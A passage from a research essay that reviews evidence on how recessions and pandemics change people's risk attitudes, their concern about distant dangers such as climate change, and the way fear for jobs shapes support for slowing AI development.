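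The professionals in March 2020 took less risk than their colleagues had in December, even though they rated the experimental asset as less risky. It may have seemed safer to them in comparison with the real market. If a crisis affected opinion on AI in the same way, people would be less willing to accept a given danger but would also think the danger was smaller. The first change would increase their support for slowing AI, while the second would reduce it.

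### Who becomes more cautious

Evidence from the general population bears more directly on how voters would react. *Becoming Sensitive* (Jetter, Magnusson and Roth, 2020) used a national panel of 22,579 Australians, who answered up to 11 surveys between 2002 and 2015, and compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones. When unemployment rose in a man's region, he became less willing to take financial risks with his spare cash. Women's answers did not change with regional unemployment, and neither did men's before 2008.

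The effect is modest. An increase in regional unemployment from 1.5% to 12.5%, the lowest and highest rates in the data, raised men's risk aversion by nearly 40% of the usual gap between men and women. If the effect is proportional, a rise of five percentage points, about what the United States experienced after 2007, would raise it by 18% of that gap. Men's unhappiness in high-unemployment areas explained only part of the effect. Because the pattern appears only in men and in one period, and has no firm explanation, it needs to be replicated in other countries before anyone relies on it.

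*Household Risk Taking after the Financial Crisis* (Necker and Ziegelmeyer, 2014) tracked a representative sample of German households from 2007 to 2010. Among the roughly 14% that attributed losses to the crisis, tolerance for financial risk fell by almost half a point on a 10-point scale. These households were also 19 percentage points more likely to plan to hold fewer risky assets. The actual change in a household's wealth over the same period had no effect, so a household that lost money but did not attribute the loss to the crisis could remain as willing to take risks as before.

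Necker and Ziegelmeyer interpret this as an emotional reaction, because losing a given sum has the same financial effect whether or not a famous crash caused the loss. Alternatively, more anxious people may be quicker both to blame the crisis and to become cautious. Either way, it is hard to predict opinion from economic statistics alone, since two equally deep recessions could change the public's willingness to take risks differently.

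### How long the caution lasts

Researchers disagree about whether this caution lasts for months or decades. *The impact of economic conditions on individual and managerial risk taking* (Browne, Jaeger and Steinorth, 2019) reports that willingness to take risks fell during the 2008 to 2009 crisis and recovered quickly afterward. The study controlled for changes in wealth and in how risky people thought the world was.

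Research on experience effects, the lasting influence of the economic conditions a person has lived through, suggests that these conditions can affect willingness to take risks for decades. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) calculated the stock returns that each American household had experienced over its lifetime, giving each year a different weight. The published version covers surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. Recent returns had the most influence, but early ones still had an effect decades later. This can explain why few young households held shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a boom.

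The effect may depend on the kind of economy people grew up in. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among Germans raised in the West but not among those raised in the communist East.

Caution can fade soon after a recession while bad experiences continue to affect investing for much longer, because investing depends on expectations about returns as well as willingness to take risks. People with poor lifetime returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, which would keep them out of the stock market even after they were no longer afraid. One bad year also makes little difference to a lifetime average. If fear causes the short-lived caution, voters could be at their most cautious in a referendum on AI held at the bottom of a recession, but might not be in one held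 two years later.

After a shock, people's patience may take longer to recover than their willingness to take risks. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) examines people who lived through an earthquake in Italy. Their risk aversion returned to its earlier level, but they saved less for seven years, which suggests that they had come to care less about the future relative to the present. Jetter and colleagues likewise found that Australian men became more impatient when local unemployment rose. Greater impatience would make people care less about an AI catastrophe 20 years away, but also less about the cures and growth that AI might have brought by then.

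### Mixed results from the pandemic

The pandemic combined a deep recession with a fear of illness, so it is hard to separate their effects on willingness to take risks. Luo, Reich and Mußhoff (2023), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, compared rural households in north-eastern Thailand before and after the first lockdown, and across villages that were shut for different lengths of time. Willingness to take risks did not change much overall, but it fell among people who worked outside farming.

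Luo and colleagues also reviewed other pandemic studies, whose results depend partly on the method. When researchers asked people to rate their own willingness to take risks, most found that it had fallen. When they offered lotteries with real money, some found more caution, some less and some no change. In one project, people rated themselves as more cautious during the pandemic but took more risks in a paid lottery. Research on purely economic crises has been more consistent and mostly finds that people become more cautious.

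How long the change lasted also varied. French students became more willing to take risks during lockdown and were back to normal four months after it ended. In Burkina Faso, aversion to risk rose by 12% among 871 women in lotteries that offered gains, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics research institute. Among the 366 women researchers could interview again 18 months later, it had not returned to its old level.

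During inflation, people can also misjudge what their money is worth without changing their attitude to risk. VoxEU's *Inflation-induced stock trading errors* describes research on such errors among more than 2,000 clients of a German bank during the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. If people invest differently when prices are rising, they may therefore be miscalculating, which would tell us little about their willingness to take other risks.

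### Gambling to escape a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a reason to expect greater risk-taking instead. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or have come to expect. Each further euro lost hurts a little less than the one before, so losing €10,000 is less than twice as bad as losing €5,000.

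Suppose someone must choose between losing €5,000 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either €10,000 or nothing. The average loss is the same. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to the power of 0.88. If we ignore any distortion in how people perceive the odds, then

> pain of the sure loss = 5,000^0.88 ≈ 1,799
>
> pain of the gamble = ½ × 10,000^0.88 ≈ 1,656

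The gamble hurts about 8% less than the sure loss, so the person tosses the coin. They would do so even if the chance of losing €10,000 were as high as 54%. The theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but this doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies the pain of both options by the same number. In the expected-utility model, each further euro lost hurts more than the last, so the person would take the sure loss.

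A recession leaves many people earning less than before. If they still regard their old income as normal, they may feel that they are losing and take big risks to recover it. *Inequality and Risk Preference* (2023) offers indirect support from 76 countries. People in more unequal countries were more willing to take risks, possibly because they compared themselves with richer neighbours and felt behind. But countries differ in many ways besides inequality, and living in an unequal country is not the same as losing income.

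Most of the evidence for caution does not contradict this prediction, because it comes from gambles over gains. The Italian clients could win €10,000 or nothing, and the finance professionals were betting money they had just been given. Neither group faced a choice between a certain loss and a chance of avoiding it.

Studies that did offer such a choice had conflicting results. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that Sacco and colleagues found that after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, people no longer preferred to gamble when facing a loss. But a study that Luo and colleagues cite found that Japanese households became less sensitive to additional losses during the pandemic, and so more willing to gamble on them.

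The behavioural economist Alex Imas has proposed a way to reconcile results like these. In his experiments, people took more risks after a loss on paper, which they could still hope to win back, and fewer after a loss they had paid. If he is right, a worker who expects to be laid off next month might be more willing to gamble than one who lost their job last year and has adjusted to living on less. A recession produces both kinds of worker, in proportions that change as it goes on.

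Willingness to take risks also depends on the odds. Tversky and Kahneman found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. By their estimates for losses, a 1% chance influences a decision about as much as a 4% chance should. If people must choose between a sure loss of €100 and a 1% chance of losing €10,000, the gamble would cause only 0.58 times as much pain as the sure loss without this extra weight. With it, the gamble causes about 2.3 times as much, so people pay the €100. The theory therefore predicts that people facing losses will gamble at even odds but be cautious about a rare disaster.

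### Which AI policy is the gamble?

To apply this to AI, we need to know which policy people regard as risky. Someone who thinks AI could bring either great wealth or catastrophe, and who expects life under a slower policy to go on much as before, sees racing ahead as the gamble. Slowing down seems riskier to someone who thinks the economy depends on AI investment, or who fears that China would take the lead. The table shows how each person's view would change if a recession made them more cautious, and if it made them gamble to recover their losses.

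| Effect of the recession | Person who sees racing ahead as the gamble | Person who sees slowing down as the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Becomes more cautious | Moves towards slowing AI | Moves towards speeding up AI |
| Gambles to escape losses | Moves towards speeding up AI | Moves towards slowing AI |

Any of the four outcomes could happen. People trying to escape a loss could gamble on either faster AI development or a ban. A shopkeeper whose sales have collapsed might support faster development, despite believing it is dangerous, because they think nothing else could revive the economy. A translator who is certain that AI will end their trade might support a ban, knowing that it may fail or damage the economy, because it offers some chance of keeping their work.

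In ordinary times, many people seem to see risks both in racing ahead with AI and in falling behind. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered American voters preferred stricter rules on AI even if the rules made American companies less competitive, but a majority also wanted America to keep its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. If racing ahead worries people more, added caution would move them towards slowing AI. However, the voters were not asked which risk they thought was greater, and a recession could change their answer by making lost growth feel more threatening.

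General attitudes to risk have some connection with views on AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, identifies risk aversion as one of the important drivers of these views, alongside cultural values and scepticism about technology. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports a study of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, co-written by the political scientist Beatrice Magistro. The study measured risk aversion with a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000. Women were about 11% more likely than men to think that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two main reasons were their greater aversion to risk and their greater exposure to harms such as job displacement.

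These surveys compare different people at one time, so they do not show that a person who becomes more cautious in a recession will also become more sceptical of AI. People's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of life, such as money and health. Research on 20,000 Germans, which Guiso and colleagues cite, found correlations of around 0.5 between different areas. A link that strong makes a spillover plausible, but someone could still sell their shares and be relaxed about AI. A vote on AI also affects everyone, while the bank clients and traders were choosing only for themselves.

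In Magistro's study, the difference between men and women disappeared when respondents were told that AI would definitely create jobs. Uncertainty had put the women off. A government that could credibly insure workers against losing their income to AI might therefore make cautious people less likely to oppose it, at least those whose main fear is unemployment.

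## How hard times crowd out concern about distant dangers

An economic crisis could also change opinion on AI by changing what people think about. Someone who reasons as well as before, and is as willing to take risks, may still give little thought to a catastrophe that could be decades away because they are worried about this month's bills. Climate change is the best-studied example of a long-term danger competing with a slump for public attention. American polls on the environment go back to the 1970s and cover several recessions. No such record exists for AI, so this section draws its conclusions about AI by comparison.

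### Climate concern after 2008

In 2010, the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared American unemployment rates with several measures of environmental concern. When unemployment rose in a state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, higher unemployment in a state was associated with less belief that global warming was happening and less support for policies against it. In California, when a county's unemployment rose, fewer of its residents named the environment as the most important policy issue.

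Google searches suggest what people are paying attention to, and the issue they name as most important shows their priorities. Both can reasonably change when money is short. But a rise in local unemployment is no evidence about whether the planet is warming, so if people become less likely to believe in warming because a local factory has closed, that is much closer to a bias.

Using American opinion data from 2006 to 2014, Benegal (2017) found in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes* that rising local unemployment and a personal sense of economic risk both made people more likely to deny that humans are changing the climate. This was true of Democrats as well as Republicans, although Republicans and conservatives were much less likely overall to believe in human-caused climate change.

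Benegal and Scruggs (2016), in *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, describe how concern about environmental problems in general similarly fell as unemployment rose in recessions since the 1970s. They attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means adjusting a belief to fit what one already wants. A worker who fears for their job may not want a policy that could raise their employer's costs, and opposing it is more comfortable if the danger seems exaggerated.

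Other researchers doubt that the economy was responsible. A study that followed the same 1,043 Americans over time, using objective economic data as well as their own reports, found little evidence that it was. The rival explanation is that people took cues from politicians and commentators, some of whom were calling global warming a hoax in the same years. During a later downturn, E&E News interviewed Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, for *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* He expected climate attitudes to hold steady even as voters turned their attention to the economy, though he warned that the situation was very different from 2008 and 2009. Political cues do not easily explain Benegal's result for Democrats, since most of the hoax talk was aimed at conservatives. But cues and unemployment changed together after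 2008, and polls of different people in different years cannot fully separate their effects.

A larger panel suggests a way to reconcile these results. *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) reports that the economy meaningfully affected climate beliefs and concern only among people in the labour force, who have the most to gain or lose from it. A sample with many retired people would therefore show a weaker average effect. Benegal and Scruggs conclude that the state of the wider economy matters more than a person's own income or employment status. Both findings can be right if people with jobs react to the prospect of losing them.

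### Does one worry push out another?

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others, because people have limited emotional resources. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why environmental concern rises and falls. Consistent with the hypothesis, as people in Japan became more anxious about a nuclear accident after the 2011 earthquake, they became less anxious about global warming and even chemical additives in food.

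Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky proposed the competing idea, affect generalisation, in 1983. They suggested that worry about one threat spreads through mental associations to related ones, so someone frightened by a flood might also become more worried about climate change. If people instead have a fixed supply of worry, a crisis should make them less worried about everything else.

The pandemic was a better test of the finite pool of worry hypothesis than a recession, because it introduced a large new worry within weeks, while a recession develops over months as politics and the news also change. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the pandemic to separate worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. Weber, one of the researchers, was testing a hypothesis she helped originate.

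The poster *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020) draws on surveys of people in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York from December 2019 to August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to Covid-19 increased, attention to climate change and terrorism fell on Twitter and in the news. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose, since the virus was affecting both.

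*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* reports regressions on 15,271 survey responses. As COVID-19 case numbers rose, people thought about climate change less often but worried about it more, though both changes were tiny. Worry about the economy rose about six times as much as worry about the climate. People also thought about terrorism less, but their worry about it hardly changed.

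In a separate survey of 5,059 Americans, each extra point of worry about Covid was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change, after accounting for party, ideology, age and income. People who worried more about Covid were not more worried about illegal immigration, so the worry seems to have spread selectively rather than reflecting a general tendency to worry. People who saw the virus and the climate as similar threats accounted for only part of this spread, so the reason for it is uncertain. In all three countries, people who worried more about Covid also gave more support to climate policies such as a carbon tax.

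Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

### Attention can fall while belief holds

A Norwegian panel study does not clearly support either hypothesis. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) compared the answers of 7,998 people in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, with their answers a year later. Worry about climate change fell slightly. The average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale in the full samples for the two years, which also include people who answered only once.

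If people have a finite pool of worry, concern about the climate should fall most among those most worried about the virus. Among the 2,065 people who answered questions about infection, those who feared it more did not show a larger fall. If anything, they were slightly more worried about the climate. The fall was also concentrated among people born before 1980, although younger people were about as worried about the virus as most older people.

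This is only a mild test, because Norway had few cases and people were not very worried about catching the virus. Also, because the questions were about infection, the analysis would have missed any drop in climate concern caused by fear of losing a job, which is the effect that matters most in an economic crisis.

Lorraine Whitmarsh attributed a fall in British climate concern between 2003 and 2008 to the approaching financial crisis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, later surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by humans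 rose slightly.

Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% to 0.064%. The public still seemed to care about climate change despite tweeting about it less. When the researchers asked people which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. For Britain itself, the two were almost level.

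People can stop talking about a danger without changing their minds about it. Attention depends heavily on what is new and what everyone else is discussing, while people can hold a belief without thinking about it until someone asks. The loss of attention still has political effects. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment by Ann Bostrom and others in which people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, the pandemic or climate change. Support for action on a danger may therefore fall when nobody is discussing it, even if most people still believe the danger is real, and could recover when the subject comes up again.

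Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the financial crisis. Opinions tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar. But the school strikes, the Australian wildfires and Britain's commitment to net-zero emissions came between the two surveys, and may have offset a decline the pandemic would otherwise have caused.

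### A model of European worries

The pandemic studies measured how fear of a disease affects other worries. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, looked directly at economic worry, using Eurobarometer surveys from 31 countries between 2012 and 2019. The surveys asked people to name up to two important issues they were personally facing. Someone who named prices and unemployment could not also name the environment, so the question measures people's priorities more than how worried they are.

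Marasco and colleagues sorted the answers into categories such as the economy, the environment and immigration, and adapted a model that ecologists use for species competing for food. Using this model, they classified the effect of economic worry on environmental worry as crowding out in 60.6% of cases. Environmental worry seemed to increase economic worry in 61.7% of cases. They propose a "pyramid of worries", with the economy at the base, suppressing the other worries, and the environment at the top.

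The result looks like strong support for a finite pool, at least for economic worry, until one sees how the model decides what counts as crowding out. For each worry it calculates

> f = ln(share of answers naming the worry ÷ share answering "other", "none" or "don't know")
>
> g = the rate at which f is changing

Suppose the environment's share rises from 4% to 5% while the leftover answers stay at 8%. Then f rises from ln(0.5) = −0.69 to ln(0.625) = −0.47, and g is positive. Whenever g is positive for the environment, the model classifies the effect of every other worry on environmental concern as crowding out, whether that other worry is rising or falling.

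The 60.6% figure means that environmental worry was growing, relative to the leftover answers, 60.6% of the time. Marasco and colleagues report the same figure for the overall effect of other worries on environmental worry, as the formula implies. Economic worry was shrinking by the same measure 61.7% of the time, and in the model this counts as worry spreading to the economy. The pyramid likewise lists the worries, from base to top, in order of how often they were growing.

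The surveys show that Europeans named the economy as a concern less often and the environment more often as the continent recovered from its debt crisis. Crowding out would produce that pattern, since a better economy would leave more room for other concerns, but so would anything else that raised the profile of the environment in those years. The European data are therefore compatible with a finite pool of worry but add little evidence that economic worry in particular reduces concern about other problems.

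Evidence from other emergencies is also divided. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review about young people's mental health, cites research showing that worry about climate change decreases during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. People might also deliberately give a danger lower priority. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses this possibility as rational prioritisation, in which people facing an acute threat compare their risks and decide to tolerate a chronic one for a while. A survey would show the same fall in concern, even though people had neither run out of worry nor made a mistake.

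### Is AI like climate change?

Even in ordinary times, distant dangers rank below the economy. In a May 2025 survey by Yale and the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 48% of Americans were very worried about the cost of living and 47% about the economy, compared with 29% about global warming. People could say they were very worried about any number of issues, so a limit on answers doesn't explain the gap. The researchers drew up the list of issues by asking 634 people what worried them most about the country, and AI was not among the issues they reported. That was more than a year before the congressional bill to ban superintelligence, so AI might well make such a list now.

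The comparison with climate change is weakest on jobs. Many people expect climate policy to cost jobs or raise bills, which gives worried workers a motive to doubt the danger. Slowing AI, by contrast, may look like a way to save jobs. If motivated reasoning caused some of the climate denial after 2008, the same reasoning could make people *more* inclined to believe warnings about AI. A translator who wants AI stopped to protect her income has a reason to find talk of catastrophe convincing, while an electrician who wires data centres has a reason to find it far-fetched. Both would be judging a factual question by their financial interests, and a recession would strengthen that temptation.

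An economic crisis could draw attention to some AI dangers and away from others. During the pandemic, threats that people could connect to the virus, such as unemployment, gained attention, and unconnected threats lost it. If AI displaced many workers, it would be an obvious cause of people's troubles, so it would probably get more attention as a threat to work. Catastrophic AI risk has no such connection to a lost job and could get less. If the crisis began with oil prices, both AI dangers might lose attention, as climate change did in 2020. After a crash in AI shares, news about AI might be mostly about debt. These predictions are based on studies of other threats, and nobody has tested them on AI during a recession.

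The two fears about AI might not separate so neatly, because job displacement and loss of control come from the same technology and are more closely linked than a virus and the climate. If worry spreads between related threats, someone who loses work to AI could become more afraid of AI in general, including dangers they have learned nothing new about. Surveys might then show steady or rising worry about catastrophic AI risk even though people rarely discussed it. A legislature guided by public discussion could pass laws on redundancy pay and retraining without doing anything about the most dangerous systems.

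Beliefs about AI may also be easier to shift than beliefs about climate change were in 2020. By then, Britons had heard about global warming for decades, whereas most people have thought about losing control of AI for a much shorter time. In this respect, AI today is more like climate change before the 2008 recession, which may have changed people's beliefs as well as their attention. Opinion on AI may therefore be less steady in an economic crisis than British opinion on climate change was during the pandemic.

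A pollster could test whether a downturn crowds out concern about catastrophic AI risk by questioning the same people before and during one. The pollster would need to ask separately about job displacement and catastrophe, including how likely people think each is, how much it worries them and how often they think about it. A single question about whether AI is one of the country's biggest problems could show rising concern even while people were thinking less about catastrophe, because growing fear for jobs would hide the change.

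## What fear for jobs does to opinion on the pace of AI

People who fear losing their jobs to AI tend to view it more negatively, and workers with that fear are more eager than others to slow down new technology. But the fear seems to explain only part of the difference. When researchers prompt people to think about job losses, their views on policy change only slightly or not at all. Nearly all of these researchers asked about machines in workplaces, so their results are weak evidence about whether a worried public would support limits on the AI research that might lead to a catastrophe.

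### Pace and jobs in the polls of 2026

In the YouGov poll of May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and only 2% said it was moving too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar figures from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Quinnipiac University Poll asked a different question in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 51% of adults said AI was moving faster than they had expected, though people can be surprised by fast progress and still be pleased with it.

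YouGov also asked how worried people were that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on. Americans split almost evenly between very, somewhat, slightly and not at all worried. Among the very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried. The 39-point gap between the very worried and those not worried is the most striking sign that fear for jobs affects opinion on AI, although pessimism about AI is not quite the same as wanting to slow it.

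Fear for jobs has also been growing. Quinnipiac, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) all repeated questions from earlier years.

| Poll | Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | General view of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 to March 2026 | 56% → 70% | More harm than good in daily life: 44% → 55% |
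| Gallup, 2025 to 2026 | 73% → 79% | More harm than good: 31% → 39% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026 | 64% → 71% | More concerned than excited: 51% → 52% |

The increase came when the United States was not in an economic crisis. In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI hardly changed while the expectation of job losses rose, which suggests that the two are not tightly linked. But the trends differed by age. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points in two years, and the share more concerned than excited rose by 16. Among those aged 50 to 64, the expectation of fewer jobs rose by 3 points and concern fell by 9.

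### How much of the gap does fear cause?

YouGov's 39-point gap is only a correlation. Worry about a job may make people pessimistic about AI, people who already dislike AI may expect the worst for their own jobs, or something else, such as the news they read, could produce both attitudes. Differences between generations show that fear for jobs cannot fully explain why people think AI is moving too fast. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to worry about jobs they relied on, but 64% of them said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over, many of whom no longer have a job to lose.

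A survey of American workers suggests how misleading such a gap can be. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 people aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Workers who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted a rate of about a third. If fear caused the whole difference, it would raise the preferred rate by at least 18 percentage points.

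Golin and Rauh then gave a random half of the sample a risk figure for their occupation, which was the average of other workers' guesses in 2020. They told some that it came from Oxford economists. A figure 100 points above a worker's own estimate raised the preferred tax rate by only 1.9 points. Workers may not have believed the figure, so an actual change of belief would probably have a larger effect. But that effect would have to be almost ten times as large to account for the original gap.

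Workers who heard that their risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought became 9 points more likely to say they would join a union, and their support for redistribution rose by about a third of a standard deviation. News of a lower risk had no systematic effect on support for redistribution, and neither kind of news made people more willing to retrain or change occupation. Golin and Rauh did not ask about slowing AI. The answers about unions are weak evidence of what workers think about the pace of AI, because a union might resist new machines or might only bargain for higher pay.

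### Worried workers in Spain

In late 2018, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues asked 3,100 members of the Spanish workforce whether the government should accelerate or slow down the adoption of new technologies in workplaces (*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, 2022). The five possible answers ranged from "accelerate a lot" to "slow down a lot". In a group that answered without any preamble about threats to jobs, 66% favoured faster adoption, 29% favoured neither and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down.

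About 1,000 of the workers also said how they expected technology to affect their own job prospects over the next five years. Of these, 53% expected it to help and 19% expected it to hurt. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, Gallego and colleagues found that the most worried workers' answers were 28 points closer to "slow down a lot", on a 100-point scale, than those of the least worried. Neighbouring answers are 25 points apart, so the gap is about one step, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither".

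The worried workers were no more likely than anyone else to support higher unemployment benefits or more social spending. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people in threatened jobs may prefer keeping their jobs to being compensated for losing them. Many of them also have middle incomes and might expect to pay for the benefits through their taxes.

Worry predicted these views better than exposure to automation did. Workers in more routine occupations were no more likely to favour slowing technology. A measure based on the tasks people performed did predict support for slowing it, but not once Gallego and colleagues accounted for worry. A worker who will lose income to a machine has a good reason to want delay. If worry is only weakly related to exposure, some of the demand for delay probably comes from people who have misjudged their own risk. However, exposure measures are also forecasts,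 and workers may know things about their employers that these measures leave out.

To test whether worry causes support for slowing technology, Gallego and colleagues had a random third of the sample answer questions about technology and their job prospects, covering both good and bad effects, before the question about pace. The others first answered questions about trade or environmental threats, or no such questions. An algorithm used traits such as age, education and politics to predict which workers were likely to be pessimistic about technology. The technology questions made the likely pessimists more favourable to slowing it but did not change the views of the likely optimists. Neither group became more supportive of compensation.

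During an economic crisis, people would get such reminders every day. The Spanish result suggests that the reminders would harden the views of people who already feared for their jobs but would not persuade the rest.

### News stories about lost jobs

American experiments have found weaker effects. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave 2,977 people a newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. In one version the company was replacing the workers with machines, and in the other it gave no reason for the layoffs. Readers of the two versions had almost identical views on retraining and financial help, taxing and regulating firms, and restricting trade and immigration, with no difference larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

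Ladreit also asked people whether firms are justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work for less, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs firms can replace. Among readers who did not know the cause of the layoffs, 36% said firms were justified. Reading that machines were the cause raised that share by about 4 points, making people slightly less inclined to limit automation.

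Everyone in the comparison had read about layoffs, so Ladreit isolated the effect of learning that machines were the cause. The result therefore does not show that job losses make people relaxed about AI. Perhaps readers thought automation was a better excuse for layoffs than the greed or incompetence they might otherwise have imagined. Those who learned that machines were the cause also became more worried about American workers in general, but not about themselves. The 2026 Quinnipiac poll shows a similar split. In that poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

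In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether people dismiss the threat AI poses to jobs because it seems remote. They told American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. Among the 2,440 participants, those who read a forecast were on average more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than those who did not. But the nearer dates generally caused no more concern than 2060, and no forecast changed support for limiting automation, paying a universal basic income or funding retraining.

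According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. The survey ran in March 2024, when respondents could easily dismiss the idea that AI would replace nurses and teachers within two years. After two more years of rapid progress, a near date might be harder to dismiss.

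People's knowledge of technology seems to affect their views on regulating AI. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and compared their support for regulating AI with that of a placebo group. The news had a modest effect on average, but a strong one on people who knew more about technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI and among those who considered it high-risk. Members of a citizens' assembly learn about AI before they vote, so news about jobs might influence them more than it influences the average voter.

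Some other experiments have found that people became more supportive of restrictions. Ladreit describes one by the political scientist Nicole Wu in which a story about automation increased Americans' demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. In another, by Massimo Anelli and colleagues, workers watched a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution. This is close to the Spanish result, and the video presented a more personal threat than a story about a food factory could.

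### Political speeches and real petitions

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), also recorded people's behavior. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

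Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Intervening could mean promoting AI as well as restraining it, but the reasons people wrote down show that most of them meant restraint. The pessimistic statement made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses.

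Their choices of specific policies were less consistent. All three statements raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education by similar, small amounts. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits and subsidies by 3 to 4 points. The balanced statement, which described the threat to jobs, therefore increased support both for restraining technology and for promoting it.

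Battiston and colleagues then offered people a choice of three real petitions on Change.org, which called for promoting AI, protecting workers from it, or both. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3%, some 340 people, did. Of the signatures, 52% went to the petition calling for both, 36% to the one for protecting workers and 12% to the one for promoting AI.

Battiston and colleagues could not link these signatures to the statements people had read, so the signatures don't show whether fear of job loss moves people to act. The researchers could compare only how willing people said they were to sign. The pessimistic statement made no clear difference, and the other two made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

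The statements mostly influenced people who started with the opposite view. The pessimistic one made optimists more concerned about job losses, and the optimistic one made pessimists less concerned. In Spain, by contrast, a reminder strengthened the views of people who were probably pessimistic already. The results probably differ because the Spanish questions contained no argument for either side, so people filled in their own, whereas the politician's statement gave them arguments they might not have considered. If so, a crisis would drive the worried and the hopeful further apart when people mostly think about their own prospects, but might bring them closer when they hear each other's reasons.

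Information can also calm people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market. Participants became less concerned about jobs and inequality, though their response depended on what they had believed before.

### What people choose when there are alternatives

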